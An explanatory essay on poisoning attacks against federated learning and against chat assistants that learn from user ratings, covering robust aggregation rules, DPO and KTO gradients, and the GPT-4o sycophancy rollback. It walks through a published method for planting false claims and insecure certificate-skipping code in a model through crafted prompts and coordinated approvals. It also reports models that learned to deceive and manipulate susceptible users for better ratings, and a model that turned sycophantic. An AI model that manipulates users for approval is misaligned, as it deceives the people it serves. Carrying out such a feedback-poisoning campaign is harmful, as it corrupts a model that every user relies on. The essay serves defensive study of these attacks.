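# Coordinated user feedback and federated poisoning: does robust aggregation protect a model that learns from ratings?

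## How federated updates and user ratings change a model

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays on many separate devices. A central server coordinates the devices and combines the updates they compute. Because the server cannot see the data, a participant can send it harmful updates, an attack called poisoning. The main defence is robust aggregation, in which the server combines the updates by a rule, such as a median, that limits what a hostile minority can do.

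Like federated learning, a chat assistant that learns from its users takes contributions from many strangers, but they contribute prompts and ratings instead of model updates. In a feedback campaign, also called brigading, several users or accounts coordinate to change a model through the prompts they write, the answers they rate and the choices they make between answers. This resembles poisoning in federated learning, but whether the same defences would work depends on what participants send to the server, which differs a good deal between the two kinds of training.

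### One round of federated learning

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. To adjust them, the training program computes a gradient on a batch of examples. For each weight, the gradient gives how much the model's error would grow if that weight went up a little. The program moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error, then repeats the process with the next batch.

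McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, gave federated learning its name and its usual form. They worked at Google and had phones in mind. What people type on a phone is excellent material for learning to predict the next word, but it also includes passwords and private messages. In their scheme the server picks a random fraction of the devices and sends them the current weights. Each device trains its copy on its own examples, going over them once or several times in small batches, and returns the result. The server then takes an average in which a device with more examples counts for more:

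$$w_{\text{new}}=\sum_k \frac{m_k}{m}\,w_k$$

Here $w_k$ are the weights that device $k$ sends back, $m_k$ is the number of examples it trained on, and $m$ is the total number of examples across all devices in the round. The next round starts from $w_{\text{new}}$. A device can equally well send only the change from the old weights to its new ones, which people usually call an update.

The design deliberately limits the information the server holds about each device. McMahan and colleagues point out that the server doesn't need to store an update after applying it or identify the device that sent it, so devices could send their updates through an anonymising network such as Tor. This helps protect privacy but makes saboteurs harder to detect. The researchers include devices that send corrupted updates in a list of practical problems that they set aside.

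By 2021 several products used federated learning. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) name Google's Gboard keyboard, Apple's Siri and credit-risk prediction at WeBank, and report that applications in practice combined updates using only a plain average. A single device that reports a number a million times too large can greatly distort an average, but would hardly move the median.

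### Poisoned data and poisoned updates

An attacker who controls some of the devices may tamper with their data and let the training software run as intended. This is called data poisoning. Its simplest form is the label flip, where the attacker changes the label on a text or picture but not the text or picture itself. With deeper access to the device, the attacker can discard the honestly computed update and send the server whatever numbers do the most damage. Theorists call a participant who may do this Byzantine, though "update-level attacker" is a plainer name.

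Data poisoning is weaker than manipulating updates directly, because the network's structure limits the gradients that data can produce. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of the function max(x, y), whose gradient with respect to either input is always 0 or 1. An attacker who controls the update can submit a gradient of 50, which no choice of data could produce.

Data poisoning is also cheaper than sending arbitrary updates. To send arbitrary updates, the attacker must break into the phone, which costs about $25 for each device bought for the purpose, and then keep adapting the malicious code to an app that changes often. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that in a large deployment an attacker could realistically do this to at most about 0.01% of devices, compared with 0.1% for data poisoning. These figures are informed guesses based on surveys and conversations with experts, but they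 are far below the 25% assumed in leading attack papers, which would mean 250 million phones for Gboard's roughly one billion installations. The low estimates apply only if the operator has already dealt with Sybil accounts, which are many accounts controlled by one person or group.

The attackers also differ in what they can see. An update-level attacker receives the current weights whenever the server selects a compromised device, and can tailor the next update to them. Someone who only poisons data doesn't see those weights. Querying the phone's model gives no insight into the training either, because the phone makes its suggestions with a different copy from the one being trained. Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore treat realistic data poisoning as something the attacker does once, before training begins.

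### From a rating to new weights

An assistant starts as a network that has learned to continue text. Its developer then trains it on examples of good answers and, after that, on judgements of the answers it writes. Judgements are useful because many goals are easy to recognise but hard to define. In an example from RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, almost anyone can say which of two backflips is better, but writing a formula for a good backflip is hard.

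Preference tuning means training a language model on ratings or on choices between answers. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three versions. In the first, a developer trains a separate network, the reward model, to predict how people would judge an answer, and then adjusts the language model so that its answers score well. The reward model can score any number of new answers, even though it was trained on a limited number of human ratings. The other two versions skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly. One uses pairs of answers where someone preferred one to the other, and the other uses single answers with a like or a dislike.

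Users see little of this process. They write a prompt and rate the answer thumbs up or thumbs down, or choose between two answers shown side by side. The developer pools these records from all users and periodically uses them for preference tuning. The new weights then go out to everyone, including people who have never rated anything.

Hillel and colleagues planted false claims in a small model using only prompts and votes. They describe the feedback pool as a list of triples, each made up of a prompt, a response and a feedback label, with no record of who gave the feedback. Training on this list counts each rating separately, so someone who rates a thousand answers has a thousand entries unless the developer prevents this.

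### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has used ratings from ordinary users to train a major product. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it a few days later because the model had become sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User feedback sometimes favours the more agreeable answer, and the company thinks this probably amplified the shift.

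It is hard to tell how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the sycophancy. The same update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no comparison with a model trained without the new signal. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded more bluntly that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

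User feedback also affected the decision to launch. Before a launch, OpenAI gives the candidate model to a small group of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their side-by-side choices and how they use it. Some expert testers had said that the new model "felt" slightly off, but the test users liked it, and OpenAI went with the users. A campaign with enough accounts in the test group could therefore, at least in principle, influence which model a company ships without touching the training data. A defence that works on updates would not prevent this, because the launch decision doesn't involve gradients.

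OpenAI could see by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a full rollback, which took around 24 hours.

This was not a coordinated attack. OpenAI mentions no attacker in its write-ups, and a mild, sincere preference for agreeable answers among a very large number of users is enough to cause the problem it describes. The incident is therefore good evidence that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can change a production model, but it is little help in estimating how many accounts a campaign would need to push the same model in a direction most of its users did not want.

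### What developers say in 2026

User feedback is still a source of training data. OpenAI's help page *How your data is used to improve model performance*, as of August 2026, states that ChatGPT improves by further training on people's conversations unless they opt out. Even if users have opted out, the company may train on the entire conversation around a response they rate. Business customers are excluded by default. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, has a similar rule. Its page *Is my data used for model training?* states that the company stores the whole conversation behind a thumbs rating for up to five years and may train on it, after de-linking the feedback from the user's ID.

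Both policies describe only what the companies "may" do, without specifying how much weight a rating carries or which models learned from it. Release notes are only slightly more helpful. OpenAI announced in 2026 that GPT-5.3 Instant "directly reflects user feedback", which could mean that the company trained the model on ratings or that staff read complaints.

A user's prompt may also enter training with a rating from someone other than the user. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Hired Contractors To Review ChatGPT Chats* (2026) describes Project Lily, in which contractors review real ChatGPT conversations. The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*, a Russian-language summary of reporting by 404 Media, reports that the contractors rate and criticise the assistant's replies and that their instructions include training the model out of excessive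 flattery. A coordinated campaign could still supply prompts by this route, but its own ratings would have no effect.

The most explicit account comes from Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company releases a version of its coding model, Composer, to users, turns billions of tokens (word fragments) of interaction into reward signals, adjusts all the weights, runs a set of tests and releases the new version. The whole cycle takes about five hours. The process doesn't use thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Daily Dose of Data Science, which dates the post to March 2026, gives as examples of the signals whether the user kept a suggested edit and whether the user sent a dissatisfied follow-up message. Participants in a campaign against such a system would have to behave like satisfied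 users, which takes more work than pressing a button, but they would see the result the same day.

A reward applied to one small part of a product can affect the rest of it. OpenAI trained ChatGPT's former "Nerdy" personality with a reward signal that happened to favour metaphors about goblins and other creatures. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that this personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, and that the habit spread to other modes. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* adds that GPT-5.5, which never had the personality, mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than its predecessor. The reward did not involve user ratings, but the case makes it harder to assume that ratings on one narrow subject will affect only that subject.

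### The two attackers compared

| | Update-level attacker in federated learning | Feedback campaign against an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker chooses | Every number in the update | The prompt and the rating; the model writes the answer |
| Who computes the gradient | The attacker's device, or nobody, if the attacker invents the numbers | The developer, on its own machines |
| What the server can inspect | The update, without the data behind it | The conversation and the rating, plus account records if the developer keeps them attached |
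| What counts as one participant | A device | An account, or just a single rating once the developer has removed the user's identity |
| Whether the attacker can adapt during training | Yes, in any round in which the server selects a compromised device | Not within a training run; between releases, yes, by talking to the new model |

A coordinated rating campaign has much less freedom in what it sends than a participant in federated learning, and the developer can read all of it. Both should help the defence. But robust aggregation compares updates from different participants, and preference tuning has no such updates. The developer would have to group the ratings by account and compute a separate gradient for each account before it could take a median. It can't do this if it has removed the account identities and kept no substitute.

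The campaign also doesn't fit well into the categories of Shejwalkar and colleagues. It poisons data, but they assumed that a data poisoner sees neither the weights nor the outputs of the model in training, whereas people who rate an assistant do see its outputs. This may not matter much when releases are months apart, but if they are five hours apart, a campaign could try a set of prompts in the morning and correct it in the afternoon.

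A model trained on user ratings can also learn to manipulate its users, which is a different problem from users manipulating the model. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on the approval of simulated users. They found that even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to deceive and manipulate those users for better ratings while behaving properly with the rest. No one in that experiment wanted this outcome, whereas a feedback campaign is run by people with a goal.

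A rule that limits the harm from a few arbitrary updates may or may not limit the harm from a campaign of many ordinary-looking ratings, sent by people who can coordinate but cannot alter updates directly. Developers could instead aggregate users' preferences directly, with something closer to a voting rule, or filter feedback by its content and source. It is unclear whether either method should replace robust aggregation or be added to it.

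## Robust aggregation and what it guarantees

Researchers developed robust aggregation to counter the update-level attacker. In each round the server receives n updates. Up to f of them come from hostile participants, and the server can't identify them. It has to produce one update close to the average of the honest ones. An update is a list of numbers, one for each model weight, so it can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per weight. Some aggregation rules handle each weight separately, while others compare the distances between whole updates.

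### Five aggregation rules

The coordinate-wise median is the simplest robust aggregation rule. For each weight, the server sorts the n proposed changes and takes the middle one, or the average of the middle two if n is even. These medians together form the new update, which usually matches no single participant's update.

The trimmed mean also handles each weight separately. The server sorts the proposed changes, deletes the k largest and the k smallest, and averages the remaining n − 2k. It normally sets k to its estimate of f. The server may delete a participant's proposed change for one weight and keep their change for another.

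The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. The plain average minimises the total *squared* distance, so a very distant update pulls it very hard. The geometric median doesn't square the distances, so every update pulls it equally hard, however far away it is. There is no exact formula for this point. RFA, the usual federated version, approximates it by repeated averaging, according to *SoK*, a large benchmark of poisoning attacks and defences (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

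Krum selects a single participant's update. For each update, the server computes the squared distance to every other update and adds up the n − f − 2 smallest. It keeps the update with the lowest total. An update far from most of the others can't be selected, but the server also discards nearly all the honest updates. Multi-Krum discards fewer by averaging several of the updates with the lowest totals.

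Centred clipping shrinks updates instead of discarding them. The server starts from the previous round's result, v, and looks at how far each update lies from it. If the difference is longer than a limit τ, the server shortens it to τ without changing its direction. It then averages the differences and adds them to v:

$$v_{\text{new}}=v+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-v)\,\min\left(1,\frac{\tau}{\lVert x_i-v\rVert}\right)$$

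Here $x_i$ is the update from participant $i$, who can therefore contribute a shift of at most τ/n. The server uses the previous result as a reference point to defend against attackers who push slightly in the same direction every round. Norm-bounding, a related method that takes less computation, shortens any update longer than a fixed limit and then takes the plain average.

### Ten updates and one attacker

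In a simple example, ten participants each propose an update to one weight. Nine are honest and propose 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.6, which average 1. The tenth is hostile and sends −100. The plain mean is then (9 − 100)/10 = −9.1, so the hostile participant has reversed the direction of the update and made it about nine times as large as the honest average.

Now suppose that something prevents the attacker from sending any number below −1. The mean becomes (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8.

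| Rule | Attacker sends −100 | Attacker sends −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | −9.1 | 0.8 |
| Median | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Trimmed mean, one value deleted at each end | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Krum, with f = 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Centred clipping, with v = 1 and τ = 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

With only one weight, the geometric median is the same as the ordinary median.

The robust rules give the same results in both columns because none of them lets the attacker gain by going from −1 to −100. They help much more against −100, where the median removes an error of about 10, than against −1, where it removes an error of about 0.15.

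If honest participants average 1 and a hostile share δ can't send values below −1, the mean can't fall below 1 − 2δ. With 1% hostile, the mean is at least 0.98, and it can reach zero only if at least half the participants are hostile. Under this limit, an attacker can gain more influence only by adding participants, which a feedback campaign can do. Whether a thumbs-down acts like −1 or −100 depends on how training turns it into a gradient.

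### The (f, κ) guarantee

The modern definition of robustness measures a rule's error against the disagreement among honest participants. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, call a rule F (f, κ)-robust if, for any updates $g_1,\dots,g_n$ and any group S of n − f participants,

$$\lVert F(g_1,\dots,g_n)-\bar g_S\rVert^2\le\kappa\,\lVert\Sigma_S\rVert_{\text{sp}}$$

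The left side is the squared distance between the rule's output and the group's average, $\bar g_S$. On the right, $\Sigma_S$ is the covariance matrix of the group's updates, which records how their coordinates vary together. Its largest eigenvalue, written $\lVert\Sigma_S\rVert_{\text{sp}}$, is the variance in the direction where the updates differ most. The constant κ sets how much error the bound allows for a given variance, so a smaller κ gives a stronger guarantee.

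The condition covers every group of n − f participants because the server can't tell which group is the honest one. In the ten-update example, the honest nine have a variance of about 0.11, and the median of 0.95 is only 0.05 from their average. But the condition also covers the group that replaces the honest 0.5 with the attacker's −100, which has an average of about −10.2 and a variance of about 1,009. For the median to satisfy the condition for that group too, κ must be at least 0.12.

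This conflict between possible groups sets a limit on every rule. Suppose n − f participants send 0 and the other f send 1. The senders of 0 may be the honest group, and since they agree perfectly their variance is zero, so the rule has to return exactly 0. But f of those zeros may instead be hostile. In that case the honest group consists of n − 2f zeros and f ones, with average f/(n − f) and variance f(n − 2f)/(n − f)². The rule has still returned 0, so its squared error is f²/(n − f)². Dividing the error by the variance gives

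$$\kappa\ge\frac{f}{n-2f}$$

Boudou and colleagues credit this bound to earlier work by Allouah and colleagues. With 100 participants, 10 of them hostile, κ is at least 1/8, so no rule can guarantee an error below about 0.35 standard deviations of the honest updates. With 40 hostile, κ is at least 2 and the error can reach 1.4 standard deviations. The bound grows without limit as f approaches half of n.

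The common rules have guarantees some way above this minimum. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, collect the formulas, which give these values of κ for 100 participants when the server knows f exactly:

| Rule | 1 hostile | 10 hostile | 40 hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise or geometric median | 4.1 | 5.1 | 36 |
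| Trimmed mean | 0.06 | 0.84 | 36 |
| Krum | 6.1 | 6.8 | 18 |
| Lower limit for any rule | 0.01 | 0.125 | 2 |

These figures are based on a looser definition of disagreement than Boudou and colleagues'. Chen and colleagues measure disagreement by the average squared distance from the group's mean, which adds up the variance in all directions instead of taking only the largest. In a model with many weights, this total can be far larger than the variance in any one direction, and the permitted error grows with it.

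The medians and Krum have a κ of 4 or more even with a single attacker, because these rules don't return the average of the updates when everyone is honest. The median of honest updates, for example, differs from their mean. The trimmed mean does better when there are few attackers, because it deletes only a few values and averages the rest.

The guarantee also limits only the output's distance from the average honest update. If honest participants disagree by more than the length of that average, an output within the permitted distance can point in the opposite direction. Zhang and colleagues describe an attack, inner product manipulation, that exploits this. The hostile participants send a small negative multiple of the honest updates, which may be close enough to the honest ones to pass a distance check but reverses the direction of the combined update.

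### What the guarantee assumes

**Robust aggregation assumes that hostile participants are a minority.** If five participants send 1 and five send −1, the server cannot tell from the updates which five to believe. Some rules need a larger honest majority. With f hostile participants out of n, Krum requires 2f + 2 < n. Bulyan, which selects updates with Krum and then averages the values nearest their median, requires n ≥ 4f + 3, so it tolerates slightly less than a quarter of participants being hostile.

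**The server knows how many attackers to expect.** The trimmed mean needs a number to delete at each end, and Krum needs f to compute its scores. Chen and colleagues study what happens when the server's estimate, $\hat f$, is wrong. If it is too low, the error can be arbitrarily large. Suppose the server in the earlier example deletes one value at each end, but two of the ten participants send −100. One −100 remains, and the trimmed mean is about −12, worse than the plain mean with one attacker.

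Overestimating is safer but has a cost. Chen and colleagues prove that when $\hat f$ is at least f,

$$\kappa\ge\frac{\hat f}{n-f-\hat f}$$

If a server prepares for 40 attackers among 100 participants, κ is at least 0.67 even when there are none. For a single weight, the rule may then miss the honest average by about 0.8 standard deviations. Preparing for 10 attackers would reduce this to a third of a standard deviation. Chen and colleagues also construct a rule that comes within a factor of 84 of the bound. It replaces each update with the average of its nearest neighbours and then applies Krum. Because this factor is so large, the result is more useful for understanding how the error grows than for estimating its size in a real system.

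The coordinate-wise median doesn't need an estimate of f, but it still needs an honest majority. Centred clipping needs a suitable τ instead.

Each participant's update enters the formulas once, and f counts updates rather than people. Someone who controls 30 of 100 participants therefore adds 30 to f, so the guarantee means little unless the operator can limit how many participants one person controls.

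The guarantees assume that honest updates lie close together. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) assumes that no honest participant's gradient is further than a distance ξ from the honest average. Chen and colleagues put a similar limit on the average squared distance. The error that the guarantees allow is proportional to the disagreement among honest participants, so if they differ twice as much, an attacker can move the result twice as far. Peng and colleagues find that, with enough disagreement, plain averaging can withstand flipped labels better than the robust rules.

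Attackers can use this disagreement to hide their updates. In an attack called A Little Is Enough, they estimate the mean and standard deviation of the honest updates for each weight, then all send a value slightly to one side of the mean. Each hostile value is well inside the honest range, and the harm comes from many of them being shifted in the same direction. A feedback campaign made up of ordinary-looking ratings would work similarly.

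The definition allows a hostile participant to send anything, so it overstates the threat from attackers who can only tamper with data. Boudou and colleagues prove that these attackers do less harm to a model's performance on unseen examples than attackers who can send anything.

### Realistic attackers in 2021

Shejwalkar and colleagues also tested attacks using the small shares of compromised devices that they consider realistic, 0.1% for data poisoning and 0.01% for manipulated updates. They studied only attacks that try to lower a model's overall accuracy.

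They simulated federated learning on three datasets: handwritten characters split among 34,000 devices, small photographs (CIFAR-10) split among 1,000, and shopping records split among 5,000. The server selected 50 devices per round for the characters and 25 for the other two. The data poisoners used many examples with flipped labels. The update-level attackers trained the model to increase its error, then scaled up the update as far as the server's rule allowed.

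Plain averaging held up better than earlier research had suggested. With 0.1% of devices poisoning their data, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.1% on the photographs and from 85.4% to 85.3% on the shopping records. With 0.01% of devices sending manipulated updates, it fell to 82.9% on the photographs and 76.4% on the shopping records. The researchers attribute this resilience mostly to sampling, because the server selects so few devices that most rounds contain no attacker.

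The data-poisoning result is more convincing than the one for manipulated updates. In the simulation with 1,000 devices, 0.01% of the devices is a tenth of a device, which is hard to interpret. With 34,000 devices it is three or four, and the server would select a compromised device two or three times on average over 500 rounds. Against plain averaging, the attackers multiplied their updates by as much as 10²⁰, enough to wreck the model in one round. But the study scores each model by its highest accuracy during training, so a model that learned well and then collapsed would still get a good score.

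The simple defences did very well when so few devices were hostile. With 1% of devices hostile, norm-bounding, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean mostly kept the loss below one percentage point. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds, with 0.1% of devices sending manipulated updates, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean were unaffected, and norm-bounding lost less than 5%. Norm-bounding takes about as much computation as a plain average. Multi-Krum compares every pair of updates, which takes a lot of computation when a round may include 5,000 devices.

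Krum can also greatly reduce accuracy without any attack. In the same study, it reached 46.9% accuracy on the photographs, compared with 86.6% for plain averaging. The data differed from device to device, so by picking a single update, Krum ignored most of what the other devices had learned.

For a system that learns from ratings, the most useful finding may be the researchers' conclusion that limiting each device's data can be an effective defence in itself. They varied how much poisoned data each hostile device could use, up to 10,000 times the average honest device's data. For the characters and photographs, flipped labels had negligible effect with up to 1% of devices hostile, even under plain averaging and with each hostile device using 1,000 times the honest average. A developer could similarly limit how many ratings each account contributes.

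### The 2025 benchmark

Zhang and colleagues compared far more defences, and against stronger attacks. They ran 15 attacks against 17 defences on two ten-class image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). They used two training algorithms, with data either similar or different across participants, for a total of 2,040 settings. Eight attacks used harmful updates to ruin the model's overall accuracy. The other seven were targeted attacks, designed to make the model give a chosen wrong answer, and some of these manipulated updates as well as data.

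The table averages their results over attacks, training algorithms and both kinds of data. Without an attack, the defences averaged 95.1% accuracy on the digits and 71.2% on the photographs. In the last two columns, lower numbers mean better protection.

| Rule | Accuracy under harmful updates: digits | Photographs | Success of targeted attacks: digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 62.4% | 57.2% | 76.7% | 57.9% |
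| Median | 72.5% | 68.8% | 42.4% | 54.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1% | 61.8% | 69.2% | 62.2% |
| Geometric median (RFA) | 59.5% | 66.8% | 62.5% | 51.7% |
| Krum | 58.4% | 60.2% | 29.1% | 9.0% |
| Centred clipping | 66.8% | 61.9% | 74.1% | 59.8% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% | 18.8% | 46.3% |

On the digit images, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and Krum all did worse than plain averaging against harmful updates. The median was the best of the classic rules, but it stopped fewer than half of the targeted attacks on the photographs. Krum stopped many more of those attacks but was worse at protecting accuracy.

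A feedback campaign is closer to a targeted attack, since its members probably want to change what the model says about some subject without making it useless. The success of targeted attacks depended heavily on the method. Averaged over the defences, label flipping succeeded 26.6% of the time on the digits and 9.1% on the photographs. BadNets, which adds a small visual mark to some training images and also changes their labels, succeeded 73.3% and 74.2% of the time. The comparison is rough because the two attacks have different aims, but it suggests that attackers benefit from controlling inputs as well as labels. People who rate an assistant's answers usually control both, because they also write the prompts.

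The most successful defence against harmful updates, FLTrust, doesn't rely on a majority. The server keeps a small clean dataset and computes its own update from it. It weights each participant's update by how closely its direction matches the server's, ignores any that point the opposite way, and rescales the rest to the length of its own update. When Zhang and colleagues raised the number of attackers from 5 to 24 out of 50 in a separate test on the digits, Krum's accuracy under harmful updates fell by about 35%, while FLTrust's fell by about 1%. Chen and colleagues object that a server in federated learning may be unable to hold representative data without compromising privacy. The objection applies less to an assistant's developer, who can already read the rated conversations and pay experts to judge some of them.

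The benchmark used small image classifiers and at most a few dozen participants, so its percentages don't transfer to a language model with millions of users. Its results also depended heavily on how similar the participants' data were. On the digits, with participants sending an update after every training step, median aggregation averaged 91.9% accuracy under harmful updates when the data were similar and 52.3% when they differed. FLTrust's average fell from 95.4% to 88.3%.

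## How a rating becomes a change in the weights

In federated learning, an attacker can send the server any numbers, but when a developer tunes a model on user feedback, the developer computes every gradient. How far one rating can push the weights therefore depends on the loss, the formula whose value training reduces. Two published losses match the two kinds of rating button in a chat product: DPO uses a choice between two answers, and KTO uses a single thumbs up or thumbs down.

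### A choice between two answers

In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derived DPO from the older method that uses a separate reward model. Both methods start from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical description of choice that gives each answer a hidden score $r$ and sets the probability that a person prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ at $\sigma(r_w-r_l)$. The function $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and equal scores give a probability of one half.

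When the older method tunes the language model to score well, it also penalises drift away from the starting version, called the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues use the fact that the best possible result of this tuning satisfies

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Here $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The last term depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a comparison have the same prompt, so the term cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The developer can then replace the hidden scores with the language model's own probabilities and doesn't need a reward model. Writing $\hat r(y)$ for $\beta\log[\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)]$, the loss for one choice is

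$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(y_w)-\hat r(y_l)\big)$$

and its gradient is

$$\nabla\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(y_l)-\hat r(y_w)\big)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

Training moves the weights against the gradient, so the bracket gives the direction of the change, which makes the chosen answer more likely and the other less likely. The factor in front of the bracket is a number between 0 and β. At the start of training, the model is identical to the reference model, so both values of $\hat r$ are zero and the factor is β/2.

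With β = 0.1, a choice starts with a factor of 0.05. The factor falls to 0.012 if the model has come to favour the chosen answer by a margin of 2, and rises to 0.088 if it has come to favour the other answer by the same margin. It can't exceed 0.1, however strongly the model favours the other answer.

The reward-model route has a similar limit. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) also gives the gradient for this case. Each choice contributes the difference between the gradients of the two answers' scores, multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1. But this changes the reward model, and the effect on the language model is harder to predict because it depends on a further stage of training.

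### A single thumb

Most people who press a feedback button rate one answer and never see an alternative. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) designed a loss for this kind of data in *KTO*, short for Kahneman–Tversky optimisation. It is named after the two psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, although it learned only from labels marking each answer as good or bad.

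Hillel and colleagues, whose experiment with planted claims used KTO, write the loss for one rating as

$$\mathcal L_{\text{KTO}}=1-\sigma\big(f\beta\,[r(x,y)-z_0(x)]\big),\qquad r(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where f is +1 for a thumbs up and −1 for a thumbs down. The reference point $z_0$ measures how far the model has drifted from the reference model on that prompt, averaged over the answers it might give. If a training step treats $z_0$ as a constant, the gradient is

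$$\nabla\mathcal L_{\text{KTO}}=-f\,\beta\,s(1-s)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x),\qquad s=\sigma\big(\beta[r(x,y)-z_0(x)]\big)$$

The product s(1 − s) is never more than 1/4, so with β = 0.1 the factor is at most 0.025. The factor is largest when the answer's probability has changed about as much as the reference point, and it shrinks when the probability has moved far in either direction. KTO therefore gives little weight to an approval of an answer that training has already made very unlikely, whereas DPO gives nearly full weight to a choice when the model strongly favors the rejected answer.

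The full version of KTO, as set out in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025), has separate weights for approved and disapproved answers. A developer can use them to make a thumbs up count for less than a thumbs down. But if approvals are scarce and the developer raises their weight to compensate, this inadvertently makes every approval from a campaign count for more too.

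### What the rater chooses

Under either loss, a rating contributes a number with a fixed upper limit, multiplied by a direction that depends on text the model wrote. The rater chooses the prompt and the sign but can't multiply the rating by 10²⁰, the way the attackers in Shejwalkar and colleagues' simulations did with their updates. In the example with ten participants and one weight, a rater is therefore much more like the attacker who can't go below −1 than the one who sends −100.

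The ceiling applies only to the factor, however, not to the length of the vector it multiplies. A language model writes an answer one token at a time, and $\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$ is a sum over all the tokens, so a long answer can change the weights more than a short one. At the model's output, each token contributes a vector with one entry for every token in the vocabulary. The entry for the token the model wrote is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave it, and every other entry is minus that token's own probability. The length of this vector is at most √2 and approaches zero as p approaches 1. But backpropagation through the earlier layers can lengthen it, so the formula alone doesn't give a simple limit on the whole gradient. A developer who wants a limit has to clip long gradients, as in norm-bounding.

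The choice of prompt also gives the rater some indirect influence over the direction of the update, because different prompts lead to different answers and gradients. How closely a rater could imitate an arbitrary update this way is a harder mathematical question. Hillel and colleagues only had to find prompts for which approving an answer would also change what the model said elsewhere, which is a much weaker requirement.

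### Planting a claim with approvals

Raters can approve only what the model writes, and it normally won't write the falsehood an attacker wants it to repeat. Hillel and colleagues get round this with a prompt that makes the model choose at random between a true answer and the false one. The attacker approves the false answer when it appears and disapproves of the true one.

For this to work, the prompt has to resemble the question the attacker cares about, or the training won't affect the model's answer to that question. The false answer also has to appear fairly often, but not every time, because of how the token gradient works. If the model gives the false answer with probability p, and the true and false answers differ at a single token, each approval raises that token's logit in proportion to 1 − p. The attacker can approve the false answer only when it appears, which is in a fraction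 p of attempts, so the average increase per attempt is proportional to p(1 − p) and is largest when p is one half. When the prompt orders the model to repeat the claim, p is close to 1 and an approval changes almost nothing, while a prompt that just asks the question leaves p close to 0, so the false answer almost never appears for the attacker to approve.

The probabilities of the tokens explain the attack's strength better than the value of r does. Hillel and colleagues also attribute that strength to the attack selecting prompts where r is near zero, but r is zero for every prompt when training begins, so it can't be what makes those prompts special.

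The prompts worked as intended. GPT-5 gave the unwanted answer 43% of the time, over five trials of 30 samples, and Qwen 2.5-7B, a much smaller open model, gave it 47% of the time. Zephyr-7B-beta, another small open model, included it in 68% of responses, sometimes with extra text around it. The researchers didn't tune GPT-5, so its result shows only that a strong model will produce the unwanted answer for users to approve.

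The researchers tuned Zephyr using KTO on 2,000 ratings. Of these, 200 were poisoned and the other 1,800 came from a public preference dataset, which stood in for ordinary users. One set of false claims described an invented animal called a wag. The researchers then asked the model to pick the correct statement from two options, without the special prompt. It picked the false claim 5% of the time before tuning and 51% after, or 65% when the attacker's prompts had also contained the plain question.

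A model that picked at random would score 50% on this test. The model that scored 51% therefore no longer favours the true statement, but that doesn't mean it has adopted the false one. The 65% is better evidence of a planted claim.

The attack worked better with fake financial news. The model chose the false headline 80.7% of the time, but it already did so 34% of the time before the attack, so the attack had less to change. In a third test, the attacker approved Python code that skips a check on a website's security certificate, which leaves the connection open to interception. The tuned model chose the insecure version over the secure one 53% of the time, and wrote it in 60% of its answers to open-ended coding requests.

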